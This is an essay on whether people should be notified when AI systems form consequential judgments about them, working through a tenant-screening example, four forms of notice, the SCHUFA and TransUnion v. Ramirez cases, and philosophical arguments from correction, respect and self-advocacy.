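# Should People Be Notified When an AI System Forms a Consequential Judgment About Them?

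## Who judges, who is judged and what notice can mean

Lenders use AI systems to score borrowers, employers use them to rank applicants, and platforms use them to flag suspicious accounts. Private users ask chatbots what to make of a stranger. The person being assessed is usually not the system's user and often never learns of the assessment. Should that person be told, and if so by whom, when and in how much detail? Credit law took up this question decades ago for credit files. It has since come up in hiring, in automated decisions generally and, most recently, in personal AI assistants.

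Suppose Dana applies to rent a flat. The owner gives her application to an AI assistant and asks whether she would be a safe tenant. The assistant searches the web, finds an eviction record for another woman with the same name, and attributes it to Dana. It rates her a high risk, the owner moves on to the next applicant, and Dana never gets a reply.

### The parties

The owner is the *judging party*, the person or organisation for whom an AI system assesses someone. The assistant is the AI system, and the vendor is the company that built and runs it. Dana is the *judged person*. Her rating is a *consequential judgment*, meaning an assessment of an identifiable person that somebody relies on, or stores to rely on later, in deciding something that matters to the person assessed. How much it has to matter is a harder question. If the assistant keeps what it found, the stored facts and inferences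 form a *profile*. A mark that singles Dana out for suspicion, extra checks or exclusion is a *flag*.

Other vocabularies cut the same scene a little differently. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) speaks of decision makers and decision subjects, and counts people who process housing applications among the decision makers with relatively weak legal duties towards the person in front of them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call someone like Dana a "non-user": she does not operate the assistant, but information about her enters it and its output affects her. The owner is the "principal", the user whose goals and instructions the assistant should serve. Their review of 58 studies traces much of the trouble to design. Standard chat formats have a single slot for human input, the user's, and training rewards the answer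 that suits that user. Nobody in the conversation speaks for Dana. (The reviewers kept only studies that described a risk, so the 58 cannot show how often such things happen.)

The owner knows that a rating exists and can ask the assistant for its reasons. The vendor may have a record of the conversation, but it has no dealings with Dana and no particular reason to look. Dana has the most to lose from the mistake and could spot it in seconds, since she knows she has never faced eviction. But she knows only that she never heard back, which would also be true if the flat had gone to the owner's cousin. She therefore has no reason to suspect an eviction record, or to correct it before the next owner's assistant finds it.

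Formal tenant screening has a similar problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that 68% of renters pay application fees, which often cover the cost of a background report, yet renters see little or nothing of the report before the landlord decides. Some who tried to correct an error saw it reappear in later reports. In 2021 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion against shoddy name-matching, because applicants lose homes and jobs when they are confused with someone who has the same name. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, screeners often match criminal records on first name, last name and date of birth alone, and false matches are common even when all three agree. The owner in Dana's case may not even have asked for her date of birth.

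The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac went through something close to Dana's case, except that he was told the reason. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, cancelled his concert after its leaders read online that he had convictions for sexual offences. He had none. A Globe and Mail report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, traces the claim to Google's AI search summary, which had combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name. According to Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, the chief wrote to MacIsaac that the community could not have him because of his past convictions, which baffled him at first. The First Nation apologised publicly, and he sued Google in February 2026, as Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports. His fame and the newspaper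 coverage surely helped, but the apology and the lawsuit both depended on his being told the reason, and Dana never is.

### From credit bureaus to anyone with an assistant

Until recently, judgments of this sort came mainly from credit bureaus, screening companies and other large institutions. Individuals could buy facts about one another. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) notes that people-search companies have for decades scraped public records, linked them to names and sold the results, often for a few dollars or even cents. The buyer then had to read the material, work out which entries concerned the same person and decide what they showed. An AI assistant does all of that and will give a judgment if the user asks.

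In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that typically needs only a person's full name and affiliation to compile a profile. It searches public sources, filters out noise and reconciles conflicting evidence. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost under $3, more than 90% of the facts were correct, and the agent outperformed human analysts. Some of what it reports appears in no single source. In one example, a student hides her name in a post about her first accepted paper, but another post about food near campus reveals her city. The city has only one university, so she can be identified from the conference's public list of papers.

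An accuracy of 90% is good enough for many purposes, but it would leave three false statements in a profile of thirty facts. An average of this kind is also a poor guide to the sort of error in Dana's case, because an assistant that has picked the wrong person may get a whole run of facts wrong together. The wider evidence on accuracy is thin. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) found no widely accepted benchmark for profiling by language models, partly because a good one would need sensitive, verified facts about a large number of real people. According to the same survey, large-scale profiling no longer takes special expertise.

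People also use AI to judge others for personal reasons. Futurism reports that a man used ChatGPT's research tool to look into the journalist Jemima Kelly before their date and received an eight-page psychological profile of her. The profile was fairly favorable, and Kelly found out about it because he told her.

Very many people could do the same. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users. Neither figure shows how often users ask for an assessment of somebody else. But if one in a thousand of OpenAI's users did so in a given week, that would make 1.2 million judgments, nearly all of them by people who have no compliance department and don't know that they might have to notify anyone. Landlords already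 use chatbots to deal with their tenants, as Bisaha (2026) describes in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, though answering a tenant's message is different from rating an applicant. OpenAI has also introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and a landlord could have such an agent do all the screening without ever reading its ratings.

### Four forms of notice

"Dana should have been told" could mean several things, depending on when the message comes and what it contains.

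| Form | When it comes | What it says | What Dana would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notice | Before any assessment | An automated system will assess people | A line in the advertisement: "I use an AI assistant to screen applicants." |
| Judgment notice | After the assessment, whether or not anyone has decided anything | A system has assessed this particular person | "My assistant looked you up and rated you a high risk." |
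| Adverse action notice | After a decision against the person | The decision and what it was based on | "I won't be offering you the flat, because my assistant found an eviction under your name." |
| Deferred notice | Once the reason for holding it back has passed | What an earlier notice would have said | "While you were applying, my assistant checked your payslips for forgery. I waited until it had finished to tell you." |

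A use notice would reach Dana early enough for her to apply elsewhere, or to mention that she has a namesake if she knows of one. It can't reveal the assistant's mistake, because the assistant hasn't made it yet. The adverse action notice would help her most, since it names the eviction, but it is triggered only by a decision against her. The owner stopped reading and let the flat to someone else without ever turning Dana down, and could sincerely say there was no decision to report.

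A judgment notice closes that gap because the assessment alone triggers it. But judgments far outnumber decisions, so an owner with forty applicants would have to send forty messages. A bare notice ("rated you a high risk") would also alarm Dana without telling her about the eviction record, which is the part she could correct. Deferred notice differs from the other kinds only in its timing. It suits checks that a warning would defeat, such as a search for forged documents. Whether a given reason for waiting is good enough is a separate question.

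### What notice is not

Asking for consent means accepting a refusal, whereas an owner who only has to give notice could tell Dana about the assistant and then use it over her objection. But a person who needs somewhere to live cannot easily refuse, even if asking her permission might look more respectful. Her agreement also would not tell her what the assistant went on to find.

An explanation gives reasons, which a notice may or may not include. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, distinguishes describing how an output came about from justifying it. "The assistant found an eviction and raised the risk score" is a description. That is enough for Dana, because the eviction was not hers. It is no use to her namesake, who really was evicted and needs a justification for counting an old eviction against her now.

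Access on request requires the judged person to act first. Dana could ask to see what the owner holds on her, if she knew there was something to see. This works tolerably when the likely file-keepers are few and publicly known, as with the big credit bureaus, but badly when the file is a chat on a stranger's phone.

An appeal, or more broadly *contestation*, means challenging a judgment or decision before someone able to change it. Notice comes earlier, and it may achieve nothing if the owner sends Dana the reason and then ignores her answer. How much she can do with a notice depends on its content. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. "We found an eviction under your name" would be enough to start a review. If the notice also gave the address on the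 record, Dana could probably show that she never lived there, which should be enough to overturn the decision. By then the flat may have another tenant, in which case the correction would help only with her next application.

### The 2022 Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was an early general statement that people should know about such systems. One of its five principles begins, "You should know that an automated system is being used". The Blueprint applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities (including housing) or access to critical resources. It also separated several things that discussions of transparency tend to merge. Permission to use someone's data came under privacy, while opting out and appealing to a human came under a principle about human alternatives.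 Notice and explanation shared a heading, but notice was due before or during the system's use and an explanation was due with the decision or soon after.

Most examples on the White House page for this principle put a person in Dana's position and a public agency in the owner's. In one, officials opened a child welfare investigation based on an algorithmic risk score, and nobody had told the parent that the agency was collecting data for one. In another, an older client with disabilities lost home care, and the client's lawyer learned only from a witness in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. The remedies suit large organizations and include public documentation of the whole system, notices tested on readers, and regular summary reports. The guidance was addressed to any person or entity that deploys an automated system, so in principle it covered Dana's owner, but it is hard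 to imagine someone with one flat to let doing any of this. The guidance also allowed that police might need to adjust or withhold notice to protect sources and methods.

The Blueprint was never binding, and its own disclaimer said that it was not US government policy and created no legal rights. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, as the law firm Hunton recorded. That order was a separate document from 2023, and the Blueprint had little legal force to revoke, but the business research group The Conference Board concluded that the Blueprint was "likely no longer operative". Its page on notice is archived under a banner calling it historical material "frozen in time". The Blueprint's influence may have lasted longer outside Washington. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits its principles with a profound effect on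 state and local AI rules, though it is hard to know what those rules would have looked like otherwise.

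## When a judgment is consequential

Few people would want to be notified of every assessment an AI system makes about them. An assistant that helps someone answer a friend's email has to guess whether the friend is annoyed, but the friend doesn't need to be told. A duty to notify therefore needs a threshold, which is hard to set while the word "decision" covers everything from a number in a database to the loss of a home.

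### Judgment, decision and effect

The judgment is the score, label or prediction, such as "likely to fall behind on the rent". The decision is what somebody does based on it, for instance refusing a car loan. The effect is what then happens to the person, who goes without a car or pays more for one elsewhere.

An unfavorable judgment, a decision against the person, and harm to that person usually come in that order, but one often occurs without the next. A credit bureau can hold a damning file that no lender ever orders. A landlord can receive a bad report and still let the flat to the applicant, and an applicant whom one landlord refuses may find a better flat elsewhere.

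If the duty to notify began only once the judgment had affected the person, notice would come too late to prevent the effect, and the judging party often doesn't know what happened to the person. A duty that began with a decision would exempt Dana's owner. The remaining option is for the duty to begin with the judgment, provided that some condition excludes cases like the annoyed friend.

### Four conditions

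A judgment is consequential if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It concerns an identifiable person.
2. It evaluates that person or predicts something about them.
3. Somebody relies on it, or stores or supplies it for someone to rely on.
4. It bears on something that matters to that person.

A judgment can meet the first condition without naming the person; "the applicant in row 14" is enough. The underlying facts can also be about someone else. Dana's rating is about Dana, even though it was based on the eviction of another person with the same name.

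The second condition leaves out plain records, such as a date of birth or a list of who applied. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction when it defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. A claimed match between two names counts as a judgment because it is an estimate that two records concern the same person.

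Reliance, under the third condition, doesn't require that the judgment be the only reason for a decision or even the main one. It is enough that the decision could realistically have gone differently without it. (Statutes set the bar in different places, with phrases such as "solely automated" and "materially influence".)

The fourth condition is the vaguest. It clearly covers judgments that affect someone's housing, work, credit, schooling, medical care or liberty, but not a streaming service's guess about which film they want to watch tonight. A reasonable test is whether a mistake would harm the person enough that they would go to some trouble to correct it. People will still disagree about some cases, such as a dating app's ranking of its members.

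### A score treated as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells its customers scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

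The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself a decision. The answer mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against automated "decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. When it applies, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

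If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might owe her the information but could not provide it, since lenders generally receive a score without an explanation of how it was calculated. The scoring would also not be covered by the article's other safeguards, including the rights to have a human step in and to contest the result.

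The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. For the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient. Such scoring is now "prohibited in principle", in the words of the CJEU's own summary, unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

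A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, called the status of the score the less clear part of the case and noted how heavily the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description. Because of that reliance, the same score is a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it but perhaps not when it goes to a bank that gives it little weight, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

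The four conditions reach the same practical result with a less strained argument. The score is a judgment, the lender relies on it, and credit matters to OQ. SCHUFA, which knows the reasons for the score, can therefore owe her something without having made the decision. The judges couldn't argue this way because the text they were applying made the protection depend on a "decision".

In SCHUFA's case one company held all the reasons, but they can also be split between companies. *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (Menashi, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, describes how a large property manager used a screening platform called CrimSAFE. The manager entered an applicant's details and received a credit and criminal history report. The dispute concerned an application for the plaintiff's disabled son. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026),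 the adverse decision rested on records that matched criteria the housing provider had chosen. The judges found no liability under the Fair Housing Act, which is a discrimination law, so their ruling does not conflict with the European one. But on facts like these, the vendor knows which record matched and the landlord knows why such records count against people, so the applicant may need to hear from both.

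### A false alert that nobody sent

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law. He had agreed on a price for a car when a salesman told him his name was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell to him. His wife bought the car in her own name, and he later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies. According to the opinion on FindLaw, TransUnion began selling an add-on in 2002 that compared only people's first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert. The next day, it sent a separate letter telling him that he was a potential match.

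Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors, but none on the other 6,332. A jury awarded each of them the same damages, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose credit reports had been sent to businesses could seek damages for the inaccurate files. A person who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, and a breach of a statute isn't enough by itself. The majority reasoned that telling a car dealer that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as a harm. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was not literally false, but the majority thought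 the harm was close enough to defamation.

The majority compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The 6,332 people whose alerts were never sent argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time. The majority responded with the example of a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver. If he never hits her, she has no grounds to sue. The majority said that such a risk might justify a court order to prevent the harm, if the danger were imminent and substantial, but could not justify damages on its own.

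The majority added that the 6,332 had not shown that they knew about the alerts, and that many would first learn of their "injury" when a compensation check arrived. Their ignorance therefore counted against them, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that ignorance was part of the problem. TransUnion had sent everyone in the class a letter like Ramirez's, but the majority saw no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had opened it.

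Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given each of these people a personal right to reasonable care over the accuracy of their file. He wrote that courts had for centuries heard suits over violations of personal rights without requiring proof of further harm. He also thought the risk was serious enough by the majority's own standard, since false alerts about nearly 25% of the class had been sent out in only seven months. Justice Kagan would still have required a real harm or a risk of one, but she saw nothing speculative about the risk that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

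A rough calculation supports her. If reports had gone out at the same rate throughout the 46 months covered by the claim, and everyone had been equally exposed in each seven-month stretch, about four in five of the class would have had a false alert sent to somebody. The true share was probably lower, because everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their report around the seven months that the rate comes from, and people tend to do so when they are about to apply for credit.

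The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law even in its treatment of the 6,332, and denied them only damages in federal court. Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* points to a footnote in which Thomas suggested that people in their position could still sue in state courts.

It also concerns damages rather than notice. Damages compensate for harm, so it makes some sense to wait until the harm has happened. Notice is useful mainly beforehand, while there is still time to correct the file. The comparison with a desk drawer is also weak here, because someone who writes an angry letter may never mean to send it, whereas TransUnion kept its files to sell reports from them. Under the third condition, the judgments about all 8,185 people were consequential.

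A later case falls between the two groups in the class. Marco Fernandez applied for an apartment, and the screening company RentGrow sent the owner a report with a false "possible match" to the same Treasury list. Judge Rushing (2024) recounts that the property manager did not know what the abbreviation for the list meant, never read that part of the report, and gave it no weight. According to Justia's *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc* (2024), the appeals court held that the alert harmed his reputation only if somebody had read and understood it, so he could not sue in federal court either.

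The alert was still consequential under the four conditions, because RentGrow supplied it for a landlord to use. Fernandez was lucky that his property manager didn't recognise the abbreviation, and the next one might. A rule that depended on whether anyone had read the alert would also be hard for him to invoke, since he would have to find out whether the property manager had read it.

### Ranked too low to be seen

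In hiring, often nobody decides to turn down a particular applicant. Oregon State Ecampus' *Why You Didn’t Hear Back* (2025), a careers guide, describes recruiters who read only the applications that their software ranks highest. Once they have filled the job, they send everyone else a standard rejection. The guide concludes that the software has "effectively rejected" people whose applications nobody opened.

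The recruiter did choose to stop after, say, the first twenty applicants, but that choice was not about anyone in particular. The ranking put one applicant in 20th place and another in 21st. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of multi-stage profiling, raises this difficulty among others. An early automated step can rule out an outcome even though a human makes the last choice, and then it is unclear which step was the decision.

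The four conditions don't require anyone to locate it. A recruiter who reads from the top relies on the ranking, and the job matters to everyone on the list. The conditions therefore also cover the applicant in 300th place, who probably wouldn't have got the job under any procedure. Whether everyone on such a long list should get a message is a separate question.

Some people miss out on opportunities before they can apply. Katyal recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Facebook used algorithms to infer its users' "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude people on that basis. After a report in 2016, Facebook removed the categories for housing, credit and job ads. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge alleging that another Facebook tool let employers show ads for roofing and driving jobs only to men. Its lawyer said plaintiffs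 were hard to find because Facebook users don't know what they aren't seeing.

An inferred ethnic affinity is a prediction about a particular user, and it becomes consequential once an employer uses it to withhold job ads. If the tool for reaching only men used the sex that people had entered in their profiles, it made no evaluation or prediction, so it would fail the second condition even if the exclusion was unlawful. The conditions identify judgments that may call for notice, and much unfair treatment involves no such judgment.

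### Favourable judgments and judgments about groups

Suppose the assistant rates another applicant a low risk and he gets the flat. His rating meets all four conditions. It makes more sense to count favourable judgments like this one as consequential than to exclude them, because whether a judgment is favourable depends on the circumstances. A score that satisfies one lender may fall short at another, and a rating of 80 out of 100 may not help an applicant if somebody else gets 90. A landlord who reads that a tenant is "unlikely to complain about repairs" might give him the flat and then leave the boiler broken. There is usually less need, however, to report favourable judgments.

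A judgment about a group, such as "people from that district often pay late", concerns no identifiable person. It concerns Dana once the assistant lowers her rating because she lives there. An exemption for group judgments would exempt nearly everything, because scoring normally works this way. The CJEU describes SCHUFA's method as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that they will behave as the group did.

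The German provision at issue in the same case is especially strict about one sort of group judgment, scores based on address data. It forbids the use of a score calculated from address data alone. If a score uses any address data, the person must be told beforehand and the notification recorded, which is a kind of use notice. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision as a whole was compatible with the GDPR, but its objection was that the provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

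### Small scores and old remarks

An assistant might take a point off Dana's rating for a slow reply, another for a spelling mistake and a third for an old-fashioned email address. No single deduction would meet the fourth condition. But the owner relies on the total, so the total is the judgment to which the conditions apply.

The effects of scores can also add up even when no one combines the scores. The employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reports on a Stanford study of people who had applied for several jobs through one algorithmic system. Among those with four applications, 10% were rejected all four times. This was significantly more than would be expected by chance if the decisions were independent, and the researchers found no such excess in comparable hiring data without a shared algorithm.

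Each of those rejections was consequential on its own because it concerned a job. But no single employer could have told the applicant that one system may be behind all four, because only the vendor can see that pattern. When trivial scores come from unrelated companies, and each slightly lengthens the person's wait on one of a dozen helplines, nobody sees the total. The test misses such cases because no single score passes it, and even if it caught them, it is hard to see who could send the notice.

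A stored remark is harder to classify as consequential or not. Suppose the owner mentions in passing to his assistant that Dana "seems a bit unreliable", and the assistant saves this. A year later, a friend is thinking of hiring Dana. The owner asks the assistant whether to recommend her, and the old remark influences its answer.

A note in an assistant's memory should count as consequential from the day it is stored only if a use that matters to the person it describes is already reasonably likely, as with a folder of tenant ratings. Any other note becomes consequential when somebody first uses it for such a purpose. Counting everything stored for someone to rely on would be too broad. An assistant's memory exists so that later answers can draw on it, so even a note that a cousin is always late for dinner would count. The desk drawer comparison fits the owner's remark much better than it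 fit TransUnion's files.

Perhaps nobody will notice when that day comes, because the owner has forgotten what he said and the assistant's answer may not mention it. He may also have changed his mind by then.

### Dana, stage by stage

The owner gives the assistant Dana's application and asks about her. The assistant makes its first judgment when it decides that the eviction record is hers. Even this factual finding is an estimate about who she is, made for a landlord's use, and it is already consequential. The record is actually about Dana's namesake, whom the assistant has not evaluated for anything.

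The high-risk rating meets every condition as soon as the assistant delivers it, because the owner asked for it in order to choose a tenant. It would do so even if he never read it, as with Fernandez's report. When he moves on to the next applicant, he relies on the rating, whether or not he thinks of this as a decision, and Dana loses her chance of the flat. She might have lost it anyway to someone with a higher income. In that case the rating had no effect on her, but it was still consequential.

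The chat stays on the owner's phone afterwards. If he keeps it in case Dana applies again, or to show another landlord, the rating remains consequential for as long as he has it. If he has forgotten to delete it, the rating is more like the letter in the drawer, at least until he or his assistant next looks her up.

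## Why a hidden judgment may wrong the person judged

Dana's rating meets all four conditions, but that alone doesn't give anyone a duty to tell her. Lawyers and philosophers have offered several reasons why someone might have that duty. Some apply only if the rating is wrong, while others would apply even if Dana really had an eviction on her record.

### The correction argument

The simplest reason is that Dana could have put the owner right:

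1. Judgments about people are sometimes wrong, and some of the errors are serious.
2. The judged person often has evidence of the error that the judging party lacks.
3. The judged person can't offer that evidence without knowing about the judgment.
4. Anyone who relies on a judgment that could seriously harm another person owes that person a fair chance to correct it.
5. The judging party therefore owes the judged person notice.

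US law already applies a version of this argument to public agencies. The Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which includes notice and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this principle to software that agencies used to award benefits, collect child support and screen air passengers. She argued that adequate notice tells people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it will reach its decision.

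Many systems have given people little or no notice. Software in Texas and California ended people's benefits without warning. Other systems wrongly listed people as parents who owed child support, and some of those people heard nothing before a court ruled against them by default. The state could then take money from their wages and revoke their driving licences. More notices don't necessarily help. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its public health insurance in six months.

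Citron also gives the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The benefits system does not class her as homeless, which can mean a smaller food stamp allotment. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that contradicts federal law. The system also asked caseworkers whether an applicant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. The woman could easily correct the caseworker's mistake, but she has little hope of finding the programmer's because the system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron therefore wanted every such system to produce an audit trail that the agency could use to write a detailed notice.

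One objection to premise 3 is that errors can come to light in other ways. Companies can match names more carefully, and auditors can look for patterns. Citron herself recommends testing software on invented cases before an agency uses it. If such checks worked well enough, nobody would need to notify Dana.

The case of Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, suggests that companies often don't catch errors in their own reports about people. Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that the Red Cross refused her a job after the screening company ChoicePoint reported a drug charge against her. The charge belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint had an address and Social Security number that would have told the two women apart, but its "instant" product didn't use them. Taylor had far more reason than ChoicePoint to look for the error, and once she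 knew about it, she found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports on her.

Taylor still couldn't get all of the companies to fix their files. ChoicePoint said it could not alter the sources of its data, and another company had a policy of never changing records when someone pointed out an error. Notice would have given her a fair chance only if these companies also had to listen to her.

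Premise 4 raises the question of cost. US courts decide how much process to require by weighing what is at stake for the person, how much the extra procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Citron expected people challenging software to lose under this test because they may need an expert to explain the code. She replied that judges who look at one case count the full cost of the expert but only a small part of the benefit. Suppose the expert costs $60,000 and a bug costs each claimant $600. The expert costs a hundred times what one claimant stands to gain, but if the same bug would have affected 1,000 later claimants, fixing it saves them $600,000 at almost no further expense. A claimant who knows why she lost her benefits is well placed to start looking for such a bug.

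Constitutional due process doesn't bind a private landlord or credit agency. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued that the due process tradition should inform safeguards for scoring systems in general, including meaningful opportunities for people to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them. This is a proposal for new law, and its application to private parties rests on moral premise 4.

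The correction argument supports notice of accurate judgments only indirectly. Suppose the applicant had been Dana's namesake, whose eviction was real. A rule requiring notice would cover her too, because the owner doesn't know which applicants he has misjudged. If he did, he would change their ratings. But she would be notified only because the rule has to protect people like Dana. If the owner somehow knew that his facts about her were right and that she had nothing to add, this argument would give him no reason to tell her.

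Even when the facts are accurate, the person judged may well have something to add. An accident had left Mikhail Arroyo, the disabled son in the CrimSAFE case, unable to speak, walk or care for himself. According to Rubel and colleagues, the screening treated old, withdrawn charges as decisive. His mother could have explained in a sentence or two why they did not show that he would be a dangerous neighbour. The correction argument therefore applies to true facts that lead to a bad conclusion as well as to factual errors.

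### The respect argument

Stanley Benn's 1971 essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons*, reprinted in 1984, offers a reason that does not depend on error. Benn was writing about covert observation, such as spying on someone who thinks they are alone. His argument can be put like this:

1. Respecting someone as a person means treating them as a chooser, who acts on their own understanding of their situation.
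2. Being watched changes a person's situation in a way that could matter to what they choose.
3. A secret watcher knowingly leaves the person with a false picture of that situation.
4. Secret watching is therefore disrespectful, even if the person never finds out and suffers no harm.

Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, took harmless intrusions less seriously. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, he discusses a stranger who invades a woman's privacy without harming her "in any practical sense". Posner counts any distress she feels as a harm, but he thinks she has a much stronger grievance if the stranger uses what he has to blackmail her. He adds that people often conceal personal information for disreputable reasons, such as to deceive others. On this view, a landlord who secretly checks up on applicants may be protecting himself from their deception.

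Benn can accept that the harmless spy does less damage than the blackmailer, since his complaint was never about damage. Posner's point about motives has more force against premise 3, because an applicant who forges her payslips is in no position to complain that the owner misled her. But most applicants forge nothing, and an owner can usually announce that he verifies applications and then verify them. (Some checks would fail if he announced them, which is a separate problem.)

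The argument applies less clearly to inferring than to watching. The owner's assistant drew its conclusion about Dana from existing records, without watching her. Nothing she knew about the assistant could have changed what was in those records.

While the assistant was rating her, however, she was still deciding whether to wait for a reply or apply elsewhere, and perhaps whether to offer a reference from her last landlord. A warning about the assistant could have changed those choices, so premise 2 also applies fairly well here.

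Premise 3 does not hold. Silence misleads people only if it leaves them believing something false, and every applicant assumes that a landlord will form some opinion of her. If most landlords used AI assistants and everyone knew it, a landlord who didn't mention his would deceive nobody. He could also avoid deceiving applicants by disclosing the assistant in the advertisement. Benn's argument therefore supports a use notice better than a judgment notice, and it weakens as the practice becomes common knowledge.

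Some inferences resemble spying. Benn distinguished between things that are private because nobody happens to see them and private affairs, which others have no business trying to find out. An assistant that infers from an applicant's posts that she is pregnant is prying into her private affairs, even though she made those posts public. That seems wrong even if the assistant's owner tells her afterwards, so notice is at best a partial remedy.

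A privacy argument also fits Dana's case badly. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* reports that theorists overwhelmingly think only true beliefs can diminish someone's privacy. It discusses an example by the philosopher Martijn Blaauw, in which John believes his father was convicted of murder and keeps it secret out of embarrassment, but his father was never convicted. According to Blaauw, John can't have privacy about the conviction, because there is no fact to keep private. On that view, the owner learns nothing about Dana from the assistant's false belief that she was evicted, so her privacy isn't diminished. A privacy argument would do more for her namesake, whom the correction argument helps least.

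### Self-advocacy and autonomy

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that researchers have written a great deal about what explanations of AI systems are and much less about why anyone should have a right to one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh tries to supply the reason in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Following T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, justified if it protects an important and widespread interest, is necessary for that purpose and comes at a tolerable cost. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

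1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Decision-makers can provide adequate explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanation against those institutions.

To advocate for themselves, people need to be able to represent their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their behaviour around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these. He never learns the charge or the procedure, so he cannot defend himself or work out how he might have stayed out of trouble.

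An objection to premise 3 is that people need only some evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that remark. Kyle never got an explanation, but apparently didn't need one for the complaint to be filed.

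Vredenburgh replies by imagining applicants like Kyle whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would hear "red" and do nothing, because they wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or how well it measured it. They need the employer's reasons for using the test before they can see what to object to. This seems right about most applicants, but even a bare notice can do a lot. One word from a friend was enough to start a complaint, and without it Kyle's father would have had nothing to file.

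Premise 4 faces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out whatever went wrong, while a full, personalised one may cost too much and still baffle the person who receives it. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people a high-level account of their rules and free expert help in using it. Her example is the Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while earning nothing in the other half. The system would calculate her income as $1,000 every fortnight and wrongly flag her for claiming benefits she wasn't entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could spot this mistake without a detailed explanation of their own case. But without the debt notices they had received, they would have had no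 reason to think the method concerned them.

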